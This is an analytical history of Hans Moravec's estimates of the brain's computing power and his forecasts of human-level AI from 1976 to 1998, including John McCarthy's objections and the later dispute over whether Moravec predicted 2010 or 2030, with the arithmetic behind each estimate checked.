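Speed alone doesn't make a computer intelligent, so Moravec needed a reason to expect intelligence from faster machines. He argued that intelligence can't be very hard to build, because it has evolved several times. The ancestors of octopuses and people separated when the most advanced animals were something like a hydra, with two layers of cells and a primitive net of nerves. Yet an octopus in a Jacques Cousteau film, faced with a lobster in a corked fishbowl, eventually worked out how to pull the cork. Birds beat most mammals at some learning tasks, using regions of the forebrain that mammals lack.

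The intelligence of octopuses and crows is better evidence than human intelligence alone. People could only ask the question on a planet where human intelligence had evolved, however unlikely that was, but nothing required octopuses and crows to be clever too. These animals are evidence only for the abilities they have, though. Crows can't do mathematics, so the step from their abilities to human ones could still be the improbable one.

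Moravec made that step seem small by rating other large-brained animals very highly. He thought dolphins were as good as people at solving many kinds of problems, and described modern man as "probably not the most individually intelligent animal on the planet". He believed people dominate because their culture accumulates knowledge. McCarthy replied that man probably is the most intelligent animal, and in the 1977 version Moravec weakened "probably not" to "perhaps not". McCarthy had the stronger case, since Moravec's evidence about dolphins and whales was mostly anecdotal.

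Moravec also explained how evolution, or an engineer, can design something so complicated. Suppose a design has 30 parts, with two options for each. Trying every combination takes 2^30 trials, or about a billion. Designing five subassemblies of six parts each separately takes 5 × 2^6 = 320 trials, plus perhaps 2^5 = 32 more to fit them together. The result will be less efficient than the best possible design, but the search is short enough to finish. By 1977 he had drawn a bolder conclusion, that anything too difficult for human technology to build should not exist in nature either. A bacterium was a counterexample, because no laboratory in 1977 could build one.

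Moravec's other argument was an analogy with flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that flight was possible, but people found it very difficult until they had engines with enough power for their weight. With enough power, he wrote, even a shingle will fly. Engineers then learned aerodynamics by improving bad aeroplanes. He expected AI researchers with fast computers to work the same way, comparing crude schemes by experiment and using the better programs to help write the next ones.

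The history of flight supports Moravec less than he thought. In late 1903 Samuel Langley's full-sized aeroplane, which had an engine of about 52 horsepower, crashed into the Potomac twice. Nine days after the second crash, the Wright brothers flew with an engine of about 12 horsepower because they had worked out how to control an aircraft in flight. They learned this by experiment, as Moravec recommends, but largely on gliders that had no engine.

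### Measuring the gap by vision

Moravec's first estimate of the brain's computing power began with the retina, the sheet of cells at the back of the eye, because biologists knew something about what it computes. Its neurons perform simple operations on every part of the picture, such as subtracting the average brightness of the surroundings from each point to make edges stand out. Moravec assumed that the visual cortex, the part of the brain that analyses the eyes' signals, does as much computing for its size as the retina.

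The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he took each picture to have a million pixels. He estimated that the cortex is a thousand times as deep as the neurons that perform one simple operation, which allows a thousand operations on each picture. The eye handles about ten pictures per second. The visual system therefore performs 1,000 × 10 = 10,000 operations per second, each on a whole million-pixel picture.

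A carefully written program on the PDP-10 took at least ten seconds to perform one such operation on a picture of 256 × 256 pixels, the size the Cart's camera supplied. A million-pixel picture is about 16 times larger and would take 160 seconds. The visual system is therefore faster by a factor of 10,000 × 160, or 1.6 million. Moravec reduced this to 100,000 because a computer may not need to apply every operation to every part of every picture. He called this an order of magnitude, though it is a factor of 16.

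The figure of a thousand matters most here, and Moravec gave no source for it. It cannot be literally true, because the human cortex is two to four millimetres thick and a thousandth of that is less than the width of a neuron's cell body. The figure can only be a loose comparison between all the tissue that handles vision and the thin layer that performs one operation.

The ten-second figure may also overstate the brain's advantage. In ten seconds the PDP-10 can execute about 150 instructions per pixel, but a program that keeps a running total can update a local average with a few additions. Better programming might have narrowed the gap by perhaps another factor of ten.

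Moravec saw that the number of PDP-10s needed to match human vision depended on how people used them. A researcher who wrote in interpreted Lisp, a convenient but slow language, would need 10 to 100 times as many. An engineer who took the machines apart and rewired the components for vision would need far fewer and, Moravec added in 1977, "perhaps only one!" If one dismantled PDP-10 contains enough components to match human vision, the gap of 100,000 comes mostly from using a general-purpose computer.

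Moravec (1978), in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, again concludes that computer vision is 100,000 times too slow, but doesn't mention any discount. He converts the cortex's 10,000 operations per second into 3 million per hour and compares that with a computer's 30 per hour. But 10,000 per second is 36 million per hour, which makes the gap 1.2 million-fold. He either made an arithmetic error or applied his tenfold discount without saying so.

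### Measuring the gap in bits

Vision is only part of what a brain does, so Moravec wanted a measure that would apply to any device. He started from the observation that things that compute a lot change in complicated and unexpected ways. A rock is highly predictable and computes hardly anything. Information theory, the mathematics of messages and uncertainty, supplies a way to measure unpredictability, and he divided it by time to get what he called compute power:

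compute power = sum over all possible next states *i* of (−*p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ) / *t*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability that the device will change to state *i* next, and *t*ᵢ is the time the change takes. If there are *N* equally likely next states and every change takes time *t*, the formula reduces to (log₂ *N*) / *t*. A coin tossed once a second has two possible outcomes, so its compute power is one bit per second.

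In one microsecond, the PDP-10 could execute any of 2^5 instructions, using any of 2^4 registers and any of 2^18 memory locations. That makes 2^27 possibilities per microsecond, or 27 million bits per second. But many sequences of instructions have the same outcome, often because their order does not matter. Moravec assumed for simplicity that it never matters. A million instructions can be arranged in 1,000,000! ways, the logarithm of which is about 18.5 million bits. He subtracted this from the 27 million, which left 8.5 million bits per second. Data arriving from a disk would add a little, and he rounded the total to at most 10^7 bits per second.

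Moravec assumed that the brain has 40 billion neurons, each of which is either firing or not firing and can change once per millisecond. The brain could then reach 2^(40 × 10^9) states in a millisecond, so its compute power is 40 × 10^9 bits divided by 10^-3 seconds, or 40 × 10^12 bits per second. This is four million times the PDP-10's 10^7 bits per second, a ratio Moravec called "about a million".

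The formula is flawed as a measure of useful computation because random noise gets the highest possible score. Replacing each of the 40 billion neurons with a device that tossed a coin a thousand times a second would leave the compute power at 40 × 10^12 bits per second, even though the brain would no longer work. A computer working out the digits of pi has zero compute power for anyone who knows the program, because each state follows from the one before.

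Moravec accepted the second consequence. He wrote that the amount of computing a device does is "in the mind of the beholder", and in 1978 he added that a calculator might as well be a rock to someone who can predict its answers. He could accept this because he wanted to know how many different programs a computer could run, and how many different brains evolution could have wired from the same neurons, rather than to measure any particular program. This makes the PDP-10's score meaningful, but not the score of the coin-tossers, which also have a great many possible states.

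Even if the formula is sound, Moravec's figure for the brain is too high. A neuron produces a full bit per millisecond only if it is equally likely to fire or stay silent each millisecond, which means about 500 spikes per second. At an average of ten spikes per second, the chance of a spike in any given millisecond is 1%, and the formula gives only 0.08 bits per millisecond. The total for the whole brain is then about 3 × 10^12 bits per second. Neurons also influence one another, so their combined activity is more predictable and the total is lower still. On the other hand, Moravec ignored the synapses, where much of the brain's computing may take place.

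The biggest problem is that Moravec treated the brain and the computer differently. He assumed that evolution could rewire every neuron, but that a programmer could use only the PDP-10's existing instructions. The PDP-10 had roughly 100,000 switching devices, each able to change ten million times per second. If an engineer could rewire them freely, the machine's computing power would be 10^12 bits per second, and the brain's advantage would shrink from four million to 40. Moravec himself gave the 10^12 figure and attributed much of the gap to this difference in treatment. He kept the larger gap because he expected people to write intelligent programs, which is much easier than designing intelligent circuits.

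Intel's 486 microprocessor of 1989 is a useful test of counting components. It had 1.2 million transistors and ran at 25 million cycles per second. If every transistor could change on every cycle, as Moravec assumed of neurons, the chip's compute power would have been 3 × 10^13 bits per second, three quarters of a human brain's by the same measure. By then Moravec had stopped counting switching events and based his estimates on the retina instead.

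Moravec took the near agreement between his two methods as support for both. By 1978 he was explaining that the visual cortex is about a tenth of the brain, so a 100,000-fold gap for vision means a million-fold gap for the whole brain. But the agreement is weak evidence, because each method involved choices that could change its result by at least a factor of ten, and he made those choices knowing the other's result.

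Moravec also charted animals and computers by computing power. The PDP-10 fell between a slug and a bee, and the Cray-1 supercomputer was about level with the bee. If hardware were the main obstacle, somebody with a PDP-10 should have been able to program a slug, and somebody with a Cray-1 could have started work on a bee. Neither had happened, though few Cray owners wanted to use their machines that way.

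### A million small computers

The essay's price forecast is premise 2 of the brain-scale argument. Moravec collected prices from 1951, when a transistor cost $100, to 1976, when each transistor in a $5 calculator cost about a twentieth of a cent. The price fell by a factor of 200,000 in 25 years, or a factor of ten every 4.7 years, which he rounded to five.

Moravec based his starting price on the LSI-11, a small processor that sold in quantity for under $500. With another $500 of extra memory, it would be somewhat less powerful than the PDP-10. By what he admitted was a crude approximation, a million of these machines would match a brain, at a cost of a billion dollars. That is 2.5 cents for each of 40 billion neurons, compared with Good's ten dollars per neuron.

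Moravec expected the cost of computing to fall by a factor of 100 in the next five years and by the usual factor of 10 in the five after that. This thousandfold drop would bring the price of a machine with the brain's computing power to $1 million in 1986. He expected the extra factor of 10 because cheap processors were about to go into washing machines, televisions and cars. He had seen prices plunge when transistor radios and pocket calculators created mass markets, and thought processors had even more uses. Without the extra factor, the machine would cost $10 million in 1986 and $1 million in 1991.

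Moravec knew that separate computers would have to work together to match a brain, and he spent two sections of the essay on how to connect and program them. In his design, every processor would send a message at the same moment. A network of simple sorting circuits would arrange the messages by destination and priority, deliver the most urgent one to each processor, and notify the senders which messages had been delivered. He calculated that the network would cost no more than the processors.

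The processors could exchange results within about a microsecond, but von Neumann's warning about steps that depend on one another still applied. Moravec proposed a version of Lisp in which different processors would evaluate different parts of an expression at the same time. He called his software plans "only partly baked".

Moravec's price forecast was wrong. A million machines' worth of power for a million dollars meant that the power of a PDP-10 would cost a dollar, but he later recalled that a workstation with that power cost tens of thousands of dollars in the mid-1980s. The comparison exaggerates the error because a workstation includes a screen and other parts besides its processor, but it does so by far less than a factor of ten thousand. Moravec had also imagined an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme, costing a few billion dollars, but nobody started one. AI researchers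 kept using machines of about one MIPS for years afterwards.

Moravec's own forecasts were already slipping by 1978. In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, he calculated the cost of closing the million-fold gap with supercomputers instead of LSI-11s. He would need 10,000 of them at $10 million each, a total of $100 billion, which he called "an offer easily refused". If the cost fell tenfold every five years, it would take twenty years to reach $10 million. Using supercomputers raised the starting price a hundredfold, although the estimate of the brain's power had not changed.

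Moravec was more tentative about premise 3 in these later versions. In an article for the science-fiction magazine *Analog*, he supposed that software development "keeps pace", which he thought plausible because big computers are a great help to programmers. Machines as intelligent as people would then begin to appear in ten years. In the 1978 chapter, he called the time needed to write the right programs a matter of controversy. He forecast truly smart machines for 2010 from a comparison with evolution that used neither the brain's computing power nor the price of a transistor. Evolution had taken about 300 million years to get from the first neurons to worms, about the same time to get from worms to unintelligent vertebrates, and about the same again to reach people. Engineers had electronic switches by 1920 and computers by 1950, and he expected semi-intelligent machines by 1980, so the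 next step was due thirty years later.

### McCarthy's objections

McCarthy (1976) replied in *Comments on "The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence" by Hans Moravec*, a typescript dated 29 May 1976, less than three weeks after the date on the essay. He doubted that the ideas then current in AI would be adequate for human-level intelligence, or even human-level vision, on a computer a billion times as powerful, which is a thousand times the million-fold increase Moravec had asked for. He also thought that existing computers, if programmed well enough, could achieve human-level intelligence and perhaps human-level vision.

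The doubt that computing power is sufficient for intelligence is easy to defend. In the early 1970s, researchers at Stanford wrote MYCIN, a program that diagnosed bacterial infections of the blood. Within its limits, it did better than medical students and practising doctors, but McCarthy (2007) points out in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* that it had no concept of a patient, a doctor, a hospital or death. Running MYCIN a billion times faster would produce the same diagnosis sooner, but would not give the program any of these concepts.

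McCarthy's claim that existing computers were sufficient is much bolder, and he gave no argument for it in the comments. The PDP-10's main memory held about 9.4 million bits. Turing had estimated that his imitation game should need at most about 10^9 bits, a hundred times as many. Since that was an upper limit, the PDP-10 may or may not have had enough. Disks could hold more, but were slower to access. Moravec had the stronger case on this point, because nobody had written a program that small that hinted at human-level intelligence.

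McCarthy then conceded that the *shortest* path to AI "may well include the million-fold increase" that Moravec proposed. This grants much of Moravec's case, since he had claimed only that trying to find efficient methods on slow computers was "a slow way to get the job done", not that clever theorists were bound to fail. If the shortest path includes faster hardware, anyone forecasting a date has to consider the price of hardware, even if AI is possible without the increase. But the concession doesn't supply a date, because the new ideas could still come long after the computers.

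McCarthy also rejected the argument that neural networks must be a good design because nearly all animals have them, since engineers can make things that evolution could not. The principle is right, but he suspected he might have misunderstood the passage, and he partly had, because Moravec was explaining why neurons served animals better than hormones. McCarthy added that evolution seemed to have spent most of its two billion years on very simple organisms, perhaps before sexual reproduction evolved. If so, the steps from simple animals to people were comparatively quick, which supports Moravec's argument.

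In the essay, Moravec also wrote that there were "known brute force solutions to most AI problems" and that only slow computers kept people from using them. A brute-force solution replaces insight with computation, for example by examining every possible move in a game. McCarthy called the statement "simply false".

Chess was the best evidence for Moravec's view. A program from Northwestern University won the Minnesota Open in 1977, and in August 1978 it won one serious game and drew another against the chess master David Levy. Moravec credited much of the program's success to its computer, which was at least ten times as fast as the machines previously used for chess. Levy still won the match, and with it a bet he had made in 1968 with several computer scientists. According to Stanford University, McCarthy was one of them.

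But chess has exact rules and a definite result, so a programmer can say what the computer should search for. Nobody could do the same for understanding a story or using common sense. Moravec didn't list the problems he had in mind, and McCarthy was right about "most". Moravec still left the sentence unchanged in the 1977 and 1978 versions.

### The 160,000-second test

McCarthy's best objection used Moravec's own figures. If vision consists of a thousand simple operations on each picture, and the PDP-10 needs 160 seconds for each operation, it can analyse one picture completely in 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours. McCarthy pointed out that Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. The laboratory's newer model, the KL-10, would take 32,000 seconds, or just under nine hours. McCarthy concluded that the brute-force solution of the vision problem "should be demonstrable".

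A slow computer running the right program still gets the right answer. It would be too slow to drive a car, but it could analyze one photograph over a weekend and identify what was in it. If Moravec had such a program and lacked only speed, he could have demonstrated it this way. He could not, which suggests that he lacked the program.

The test is even more damaging if Moravec keeps the discount he allowed himself. McCarthy's calculation applies every operation to every pixel, and he said he wanted more than a factor of 16 for leaving some out. With the factor of 16 alone, a complete analysis of one picture would take 10,000 seconds on the old machine and 2,000 seconds, or just over half an hour, on the KL-10.

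Moravec's best answer is that McCarthy counted the time needed to run a vision program but not the time needed to find one. Nobody knew which thousand operations to use. In the 1977 version Moravec added the passage about the Cart, where judging a single change took tens of pictures, though he did not present it as a reply. At 160,000 seconds each, thirty pictures would keep the PDP-10 busy for 56 days, so a researcher could run only about six experiments a year and would be unlikely to discover how vision works.

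With this answer, Moravec explains why he could not pass the test, but he also concedes part of McCarthy's argument. He had no known brute-force solution that only needed a faster computer. A search was still needed, and nobody could say how long it would take even on a fast machine. The discount is a problem here too, because with it the thirty pictures take less than four days on the PDP-10 and about 17 hours on the KL-10.

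The later history of the Cart gives both Moravec and McCarthy some support. The first obstacle-avoiding program tracked features as the Cart rolled forward, and it got the wrong answer 10 to 20% of the time. Around then, Moravec was keeping small lizards in a terrarium, and he noticed that a lizard would fix one eye on a fly and sway its head from side to side before it pounced. He built a device that slid the camera sideways in the same way. This solved the problem on the computers he already had, which is how McCarthy would have expected progress to come. But the method also needed more computing, because it gave the program many overlapping pictures of the same scene.

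Slowness caused some errors that more computing time could not fix. In an outdoor trial the Cart avoided two obstacles and hit a third, and Moravec blamed the collision partly on shadows that moved while the Cart was creeping along. McCarthy's test uses a still photograph, which would not change during a 44-hour computation, whereas a robot has to deal with a world that changes while it computes.

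### Newtons and Einsteins

Moravec ended the 1976 essay, in a section he titled "Bombast", by asking why other researchers ignored the need for enormously faster computers, which seemed obvious to him. He suspected wishful thinking, and a fear that admitting the need would make AI look impractical and cost it funding. He also accused influential people in the field of snobbery. He said they wanted AI to be like theoretical physics, with the machines following easily once someone found the laws of intelligence. Moravec thought AI was closer to engineering, and asked where space travel would be if the rocket pioneers had waited for universal laws of rocket construction.

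These explanations of why people might hold a view don't show whether the view is wrong. Four years later, in his thesis, Moravec called computer vision "tender and undeveloped" and said that very little earlier work had helped with his program. This sounds as if the field lacked ideas more than processors, though he would have said that the lack of processors had caused the lack of ideas.

McCarthy held to his position for the rest of his career. In 2007 he wrote that the computers of thirty years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". In 1977, Moravec was waiting several minutes for each picture. McCarthy also maintained that when a computer needs a lot of computation to do as well as a person, its designers do not understand how to do the task efficiently. His example was chess programs, which examined millions of positions as a substitute for understanding.

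That is a reasonable complaint about chess programs, but it makes McCarthy's main claim very hard to test. He could blame any failure on a slow computer on missing ideas, and say that any success on a fast one came from using speed to make up for them. Only a person-like program running on a PDP-10 could prove the claim, and no result could disprove it. Moravec's forecast specified a year and a price, so people could check it, and it turned out to be wrong.

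McCarthy did not think anyone could predict when human-level AI would arrive. If it depends on fundamental ideas that nobody has had yet, a chart of transistor prices cannot show the date. When people asked him in 1987 how long it would take, he would only say between 5 and 500 years.

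## The retina estimate and the dates in Mind Children, 1988

Unlike McCarthy, Moravec named a date, and he kept revising it. By the mid-1980s he no longer expected anyone to set aside even a supercomputer for AI, and he decided to redo his estimates more carefully in a book, *Mind Children* (Harvard University Press, 1988).

The publisher asked McCarthy to review the manuscript. In *Review of Moravec's Mind Children*, McCarthy (1986) recommended publication but wanted Moravec to be franker about his wishful thinking. He found the extrapolations of computer power "rather dull, though not inaccurate". In 1976, too, he had objected to what Moravec expected fast computers to achieve, not to the forecast that they would become cheap.

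### From switches to the retina

In the 1970s Moravec had estimated the brain's computing power partly from how often its neurons could switch, which didn't show how much useful work each switch does. For the book he based his estimate purely on function, by asking how many calculations a computer needs to do the same job as a piece of nervous tissue.

Moravec chose the retina again because neuroscientists had worked out that it detects edges and motion, and robot builders had written programs for both. In his experience, one such detection took about 100 calculations. According to Carlsmith, Moravec multiplied this by the million fibres of the optic nerve and by ten images a second to get 10^9 calculations per second. A Cray 2, a leading supercomputer of the time, could do about as many. Moravec then multiplied by 10,000 to cover the rest of the brain, which gave 10^13 calculations per second.

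Unlike the 1976 estimate, which was a multiple of a PDP-10's power, the new one was an absolute number and did not go out of date with each new computer. It was also less open to McCarthy's complaint that a real brute-force solution should already work on a slow machine, because people had already written programs to detect edges and motion. Nobody had written a program that did the work of the visual cortex, let alone the rest of the brain.

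The figure is incomplete even for the retina. Carlsmith lists other things the retina does, such as anticipating where a moving object will be and adapting to changes in light. The rate of ten images a second is also debatable. In *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, Merkle (1989) made a similar calculation with 100 images a second and got 10^10 for the retina, ten times Moravec's figure.

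### Where the 10,000 came from

Moravec's accounts of the scaling factor are hard to reconcile. In 2004 he recalled that he had extrapolated from the retina to the brain "by neuron count". But he gives the retina about 100 million neurons in the third chapter of his 1998 book, *Robot*, and the brain 100 billion in *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998). That ratio of 1,000 would make the brain's power 10^12 operations per second, not 10^13.

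Moravec may have used a different count of the retina's neurons in the 1980s. In *Robots That Rove* (Moravec 1984), he estimates only 20 million for the retina and 100 billion for animals of near-human ability. The ratio is 5,000, which is 10,000 to the nearest order of magnitude.

The 1984 essay also contains a second way to calculate the same number. Moravec kept his unsourced 1976 factor of a thousand for the depth of the visual cortex, and he took the whole brain to be ten times the size of the visual system. Multiplying the two gives 10,000. If he used this calculation in the book, the new estimate depends on the weakest number in the old one.

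A third possibility is that Moravec compromised between two ways of measuring size. Scaling by count gives 1,000. In 1998 he scaled by volume and got 100,000, which is higher because neurons in the retina are small and tightly packed. Clark (1997), in *NEURO*, a mailing-list post defending Moravec, puts their density at 100 times that of any other part of the brain. In orders of magnitude, 10,000 is halfway between the two figures. Moravec's recollection supports the first explanation, but he was looking back after sixteen years.

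Merkle's calculation shows that the neuron count could do little to narrow estimates of the brain's computing power. He used a textbook figure of 10^10 to 10^12 neurons for the brain, which made it 100 to 10,000 times the size of the retina and gave an estimate of 10^12 to 10^14 operations per second. He considered this "in good agreement" with Moravec, though a range that wide would also have agreed with many other estimates.

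Whichever measure Moravec used, he had to assume that the rest of the brain does about as much computing for its size as the retina. The physicist Roger Penrose, reviewing the book for The New York Review of Books in 1990, thought too little was known about what the parts of the brain do for such extrapolations "to carry much weight". Penrose did not believe that thinking is computation, but he allowed that the case was not absurd for someone who did.

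### Moravec's paradox

Moravec argued that chess and algebra are a poor guide to what a brain can do. He was answering people who thought 10^13 was far too high. Ordinary computers could already compete with people at chess and algebra, which seemed strange if a brain was worth ten thousand supercomputers.

Moravec (1991) writes in *The Universal Robot* that AI researchers were shocked in the early 1970s when they connected their programs to cameras and mechanical arms. Programs for pure reasoning worked about as well and as fast as college freshmen, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, often failed completely, and could do much worse than a six-month-old baby. By 1991 Carnegie Mellon had two desk-sized computers that played chess at the level of the world's top 100 players if somebody typed in the moves. A machine that could find and move the pieces on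 a normal board was still complicated and unreliable.

People now use the name "Moravec's paradox" for the observation that perception and movement, which are easy for a small child, are harder for machines than the formal reasoning that adults find difficult.

Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. He calls deliberate reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought" in a passage from *Mind Children* quoted in *No Loyalty to DNA*, Leithauser's 1989 review for *The New Yorker*. He says it works only because much older and more powerful unconscious skills support it. Animals have needed to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has organised large parts of the brain to do it efficiently. According to the 1984 essay, people have practised abstract thought for only a few thousand years, and they are bad at it, so a computer needs very little power to match them.

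In 1984 Moravec calculated that about a thousand neurons, a hundred-millionth of the brain, could add a thousand numbers a second if they were wired as an adding circuit. He thought vision used its neurons about as efficiently as such a circuit would.

This reasoning supports the estimate. It explains why McCarthy could look at programs for logic and conclude that existing computers were fast enough, since for logic they perhaps were. Moravec suggests in the book that the sensory and motor parts of the brain may have a million times the "effective computational power" of the conscious part. A millionth of 10^13 operations per second is 10^7, or 10 MIPS, for conscious thought. AI researchers' computers ran at about 1 MIPS, so on this view they should have been nearly adequate for reasoning and hopeless at vision, as they were.

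The paradox also supports choosing the retina as a sample. If natural selection has made vision efficient, a programmer is unlikely to find a method that needs a thousandth of the computation, so the amount of computation a vision program needs is a fair measure of the tissue's power. A sample from the reasoning parts of the brain would have given a far too low total. In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec (2000) still held that the belief that hardware was adequate could seem plausible for reasoning but was "preposterous for sensing", because the eyes and ears deliver megabytes of raw data every second.

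Neither kind of support is very strong. Moravec probably got the factor of a million by comparing people with computers, since in 1991 he rated average computers about equal to people in narrow areas of reasoning and a million times worse at perception. If so, the agreement with 1 MIPS machines follows from how he got the factor and isn't independent evidence. A whole brain wired like his imaginary adder would also perform only 10^11 additions a second, a hundredth of the estimated 10^13 operations. A real neuron that sums thousands of inputs does more than a switch in an adding circuit, so the two figures may be compatible, but he did not show that they were.

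The paradox might also have arisen because nobody knew what to put in a vision program, as McCarthy would have said. People can write down the rules of chess and logic because they learned them as rules, but they cannot write down how they recognise a cup. The robots that Moravec describes were often wrong as well as slow. The gap between chess and vision fits both this explanation and a lack of computing power, so it cannot show that vision programs were bad because they lacked 10^13 operations per second.

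Penrose instead objected to the word "equivalence". Moravec compared the robots of the 1980s with spiders, but computers also do scientific calculations that spiders can't. Penrose argued that a general-purpose computer that could also do everything a spider does would be "enormously superior" to the spider. Moravec could accept this, because he expected machines to reason far better than people by the time they could see and move as well as people do. "Human equivalence" is therefore a demanding standard for the forecast, since a machine reaches it only when its worst abilities match those of people.

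### 2010 or 2030

The disputed sentence in *Mind Children* forecasts the price of hardware. Moravec wrote that if computers kept improving at the same rate, "the 10 teraops required for a humanlike computer" (10^13 operations per second) would be available for $10 million before 2010 and "in a $1,000 personal computer by 2030". The price falls by a factor of 10,000 in twenty years, or tenfold every five years, so a scaling factor ten times too small or too large would move either date by only five years.

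The sentence gives two dates for premise 2, that the hardware becomes affordable, depending on who is buying it. Much later, people disputed which date Moravec took as the one for human-level AI.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, used the first date in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). In this imaginary dialogue, Moravec presents his new book in 1988 and announces that it projects strong AI "in 2010 or thereabouts". The fictional Moravec reasons that the brain does 10^13 operations per second, that supercomputers will do as many by about 2010, and that strong AI should therefore arrive around then. The date also appears in *Hans Moravec*, an index to the blog Astral Codex Ten, which records a February 2022 article saying that Moravec "predicted human-level AI by 2010".

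Carl Shulman, Paul Christiano, Jacob Cannell and others replied that Yudkowsky had misread the book and that Moravec meant about 2030. The relevant part of the book is headed "Human equivalence in 40 years", which points to 2028. A page or two later, Moravec describes "the robot who will work alongside us in half a century", which would be 2038. Its reasoning would be "astonishingly better than a human's", and its senses and movement about as good as ours. They also pointed out that Moravec thought progress in AI depended on the computers that most researchers could use, and few researchers had $10 million machines to themselves.

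Reading 2010 as Moravec's forecast is defensible. He called the $10 million machine "humanlike", and if hardware is the main obstacle, the first laboratory with enough of it should have a good chance of success. He had reasoned similarly in the 1984 essay, where he estimated that human equivalence required a millionfold increase over medium-sized computers, expected a thousandfold increase per decade, and so put it twenty years away, in 2004.

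But Moravec replaced that forecast in *Mind Children*, and the date Yudkowsky attributes to the book is close to the old one. The artificial person with the "astonishingly better" reasoning first appears in the 1984 essay, shortly after the forecast of twenty years. Moravec reused the description in the book almost word for word, but moved it to half a century away. He is unlikely to have done this if he still expected such machines around 2010. In the preface to *Robot*, Moravec (1998) explains that updates of his *Analog* article had predicted human competence in multimillion-dollar computers in twenty years, and that in *Mind Children* he "rescheduled" it for ten-thousand-dollar personal computers in forty.

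Readers at the time understood the book the same way Moravec did in 1998, when ten years had passed and he may have had a motive to remember a later date. Penrose wrote in February 1990 that Moravec expected "a mere forty years" to pass before robots achieved human equivalence, and referred to the forty-year span several times. In the book's description, which the Social Science Research Council reproduces, machines reach human equivalence "within forty years", in perception and action as well as reasoning. In 1991 Moravec gave a timetable for four generations of robots, and put the one that could reason and had most human abilities between 2030 and 2040.

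Moravec's later recollections differ from the book on price. In 2004 he remembered predicting 10 trillion operations per second in a $10,000 computer "by about 2020 or 2030", but the book predicts a $1,000 computer with that power by 2030. On the book's curve, the price would fall to $10,000 around 2025, in the middle of the range he remembered. His memory of the price was off by a factor of ten, which corresponds to five years on the curve. He did not mention 2010 as a date for intelligence in either recollection.

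Shulman, Christiano and Cannell therefore have a much stronger argument. Moravec expected human-level machines around 2030, perhaps some years later, and gave 2010 only as the year by which a very expensive computer would have the necessary power. The 2010 date was cautious enough, since in 2004 he reported that Virginia Tech had connected 1,100 Macintosh computers, for about $6 million, into a machine that exceeded 10 trillion operations per second.

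If Moravec meant 2010, his forecast was eleven years overdue when Yudkowsky attacked it in 2021, but if he meant 2028, it had seven years left. Yudkowsky's general objection, that a graph of computing power cannot show how much of it AI will need, applies to either date. Waiting for a cheaper computer gives programmers twenty more years to work out the software, but Moravec had no calculation to show that this would be enough.

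## The 1998 estimate of 100 million MIPS

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimated the brain's computing power at 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second, and expected home computers to reach that speed before 2030. The estimate of computing power was ten times the one he gave in *Mind Children* ten years earlier, but his forecast date was almost unchanged.

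### Two lines of arithmetic

Like the 1988 estimate, the 1998 one starts with the retina. Its light-sensitive cells pass their signals to bipolar cells, which pass them on to ganglion cells. Two other kinds of neuron, horizontal and amacrine cells, make sideways connections, so a ganglion cell responds to how the light at one spot differs from the light around it, or from the light a moment earlier. Each ganglion cell sends one fibre down the optic nerve.

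The first step of the calculation is unchanged. A million fibres each signal an edge or a movement ten times a second, and a robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each signal.

1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 10^9 instructions per second = 1,000 MIPS

He then says that the human brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina.

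1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS

The whole tenfold increase since *Mind Children* therefore comes from the second line.

The numbers in the first line are reasonable for edges and motion, though the retina does other things too. Kolb's *Facts and Figures concerning the human retina* lists counts of optic nerve fibres ranging from about 565,000 to 1.2 million. Barak Pearlmutter, one of the experts Carlsmith consulted, expected Moravec's figures for robot vision to be accurate. The rate of ten per second is less certain. Moravec chose it because people cannot distinguish separate images that come any faster, but he acknowledged that they can see a light flicker at up to about 50 flashes a second. At a rate of 50 per second, the estimate for the retina would be 5,000 MIPS.

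### A thousand instructions per neuron

Moravec gives the brain 100 billion neurons, so 10^14 instructions per second allows 1,000 per second for each neuron. He admits that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 precisely timed pulses a second. At that rate, the program would have one instruction for each pulse and none left for the synapses. By his figures, each neuron has about 1,000 synapses. If the neurons sending signals through them fire ten times a second on average, 10,000 signals arrive every second, and the program has a tenth of an instruction for each.

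The estimate only makes sense as functional equivalence. Moravec had in mind very efficient programs that imitate what a group of about a thousand neurons accomplishes together. He allotted each group a million instructions per second, or 1 MIPS, which the programmer may use in any way that produces the right result. This assumes that the details inside the group don't matter to the rest of the brain, and that somebody can find a program that leaves them out. Moravec had such a program for edge and motion detection, but he was assuming that one exists for the other 99.999% of the brain.

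Moravec says the retina has about 100 million neurons, so 1,000 MIPS comes to ten instructions per second for each. An average neuron elsewhere in the brain gets about 1,000, a hundred times as many, because he scaled by volume and it takes up a hundred times as much room. This assumes that the average brain neuron does a hundred times as much useful work as the average neuron in the retina.

That may well be true, because most of the retina's cells do very little processing. Kolb cites 110 to 125 million rods and 6.4 million cones, the cells that detect light, which is already more than Moravec's total for the whole retina. A robot's camera does their job, so they account for hardly any of the 1,000 MIPS. But if that is the reason for preferring volume to neuron count, leaving out the rods and cones would correct the count without a change of method.

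### How large is a retina?

Moravec describes the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. Its volume would then be at most 1 × 1 × 0.05 = 0.05 cubic centimetres, so the brain is at least 30,000 times as large. A ratio of 100,000 would require a square retina with sides of about 5.5 millimetres.

The real retina is much bigger than that. Kolb gives its area as 1,094 square millimetres, or about 11 square centimetres. BioNumbers, a Harvard database of biological quantities, gives the calculation behind this figure. An eyeball 22 millimetres across has an inner surface of 1,521 square millimetres, and the retina covers 72% of it. A separate calculation from 1974 gave 1,065 square millimetres, so the area is not in much doubt.

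The measurements on Kolb's page put the retina's thickness between 0.08 millimetres at its outer edge and 0.32 around the centre of vision, although the page also gives the common loose figure of half a millimetre. The measured range gives the retina a volume of 0.09 to 0.35 cubic centimetres. The brain is then between 4,300 and 17,000 times as large, which gives an estimate of 4 to 17 million MIPS for the brain.

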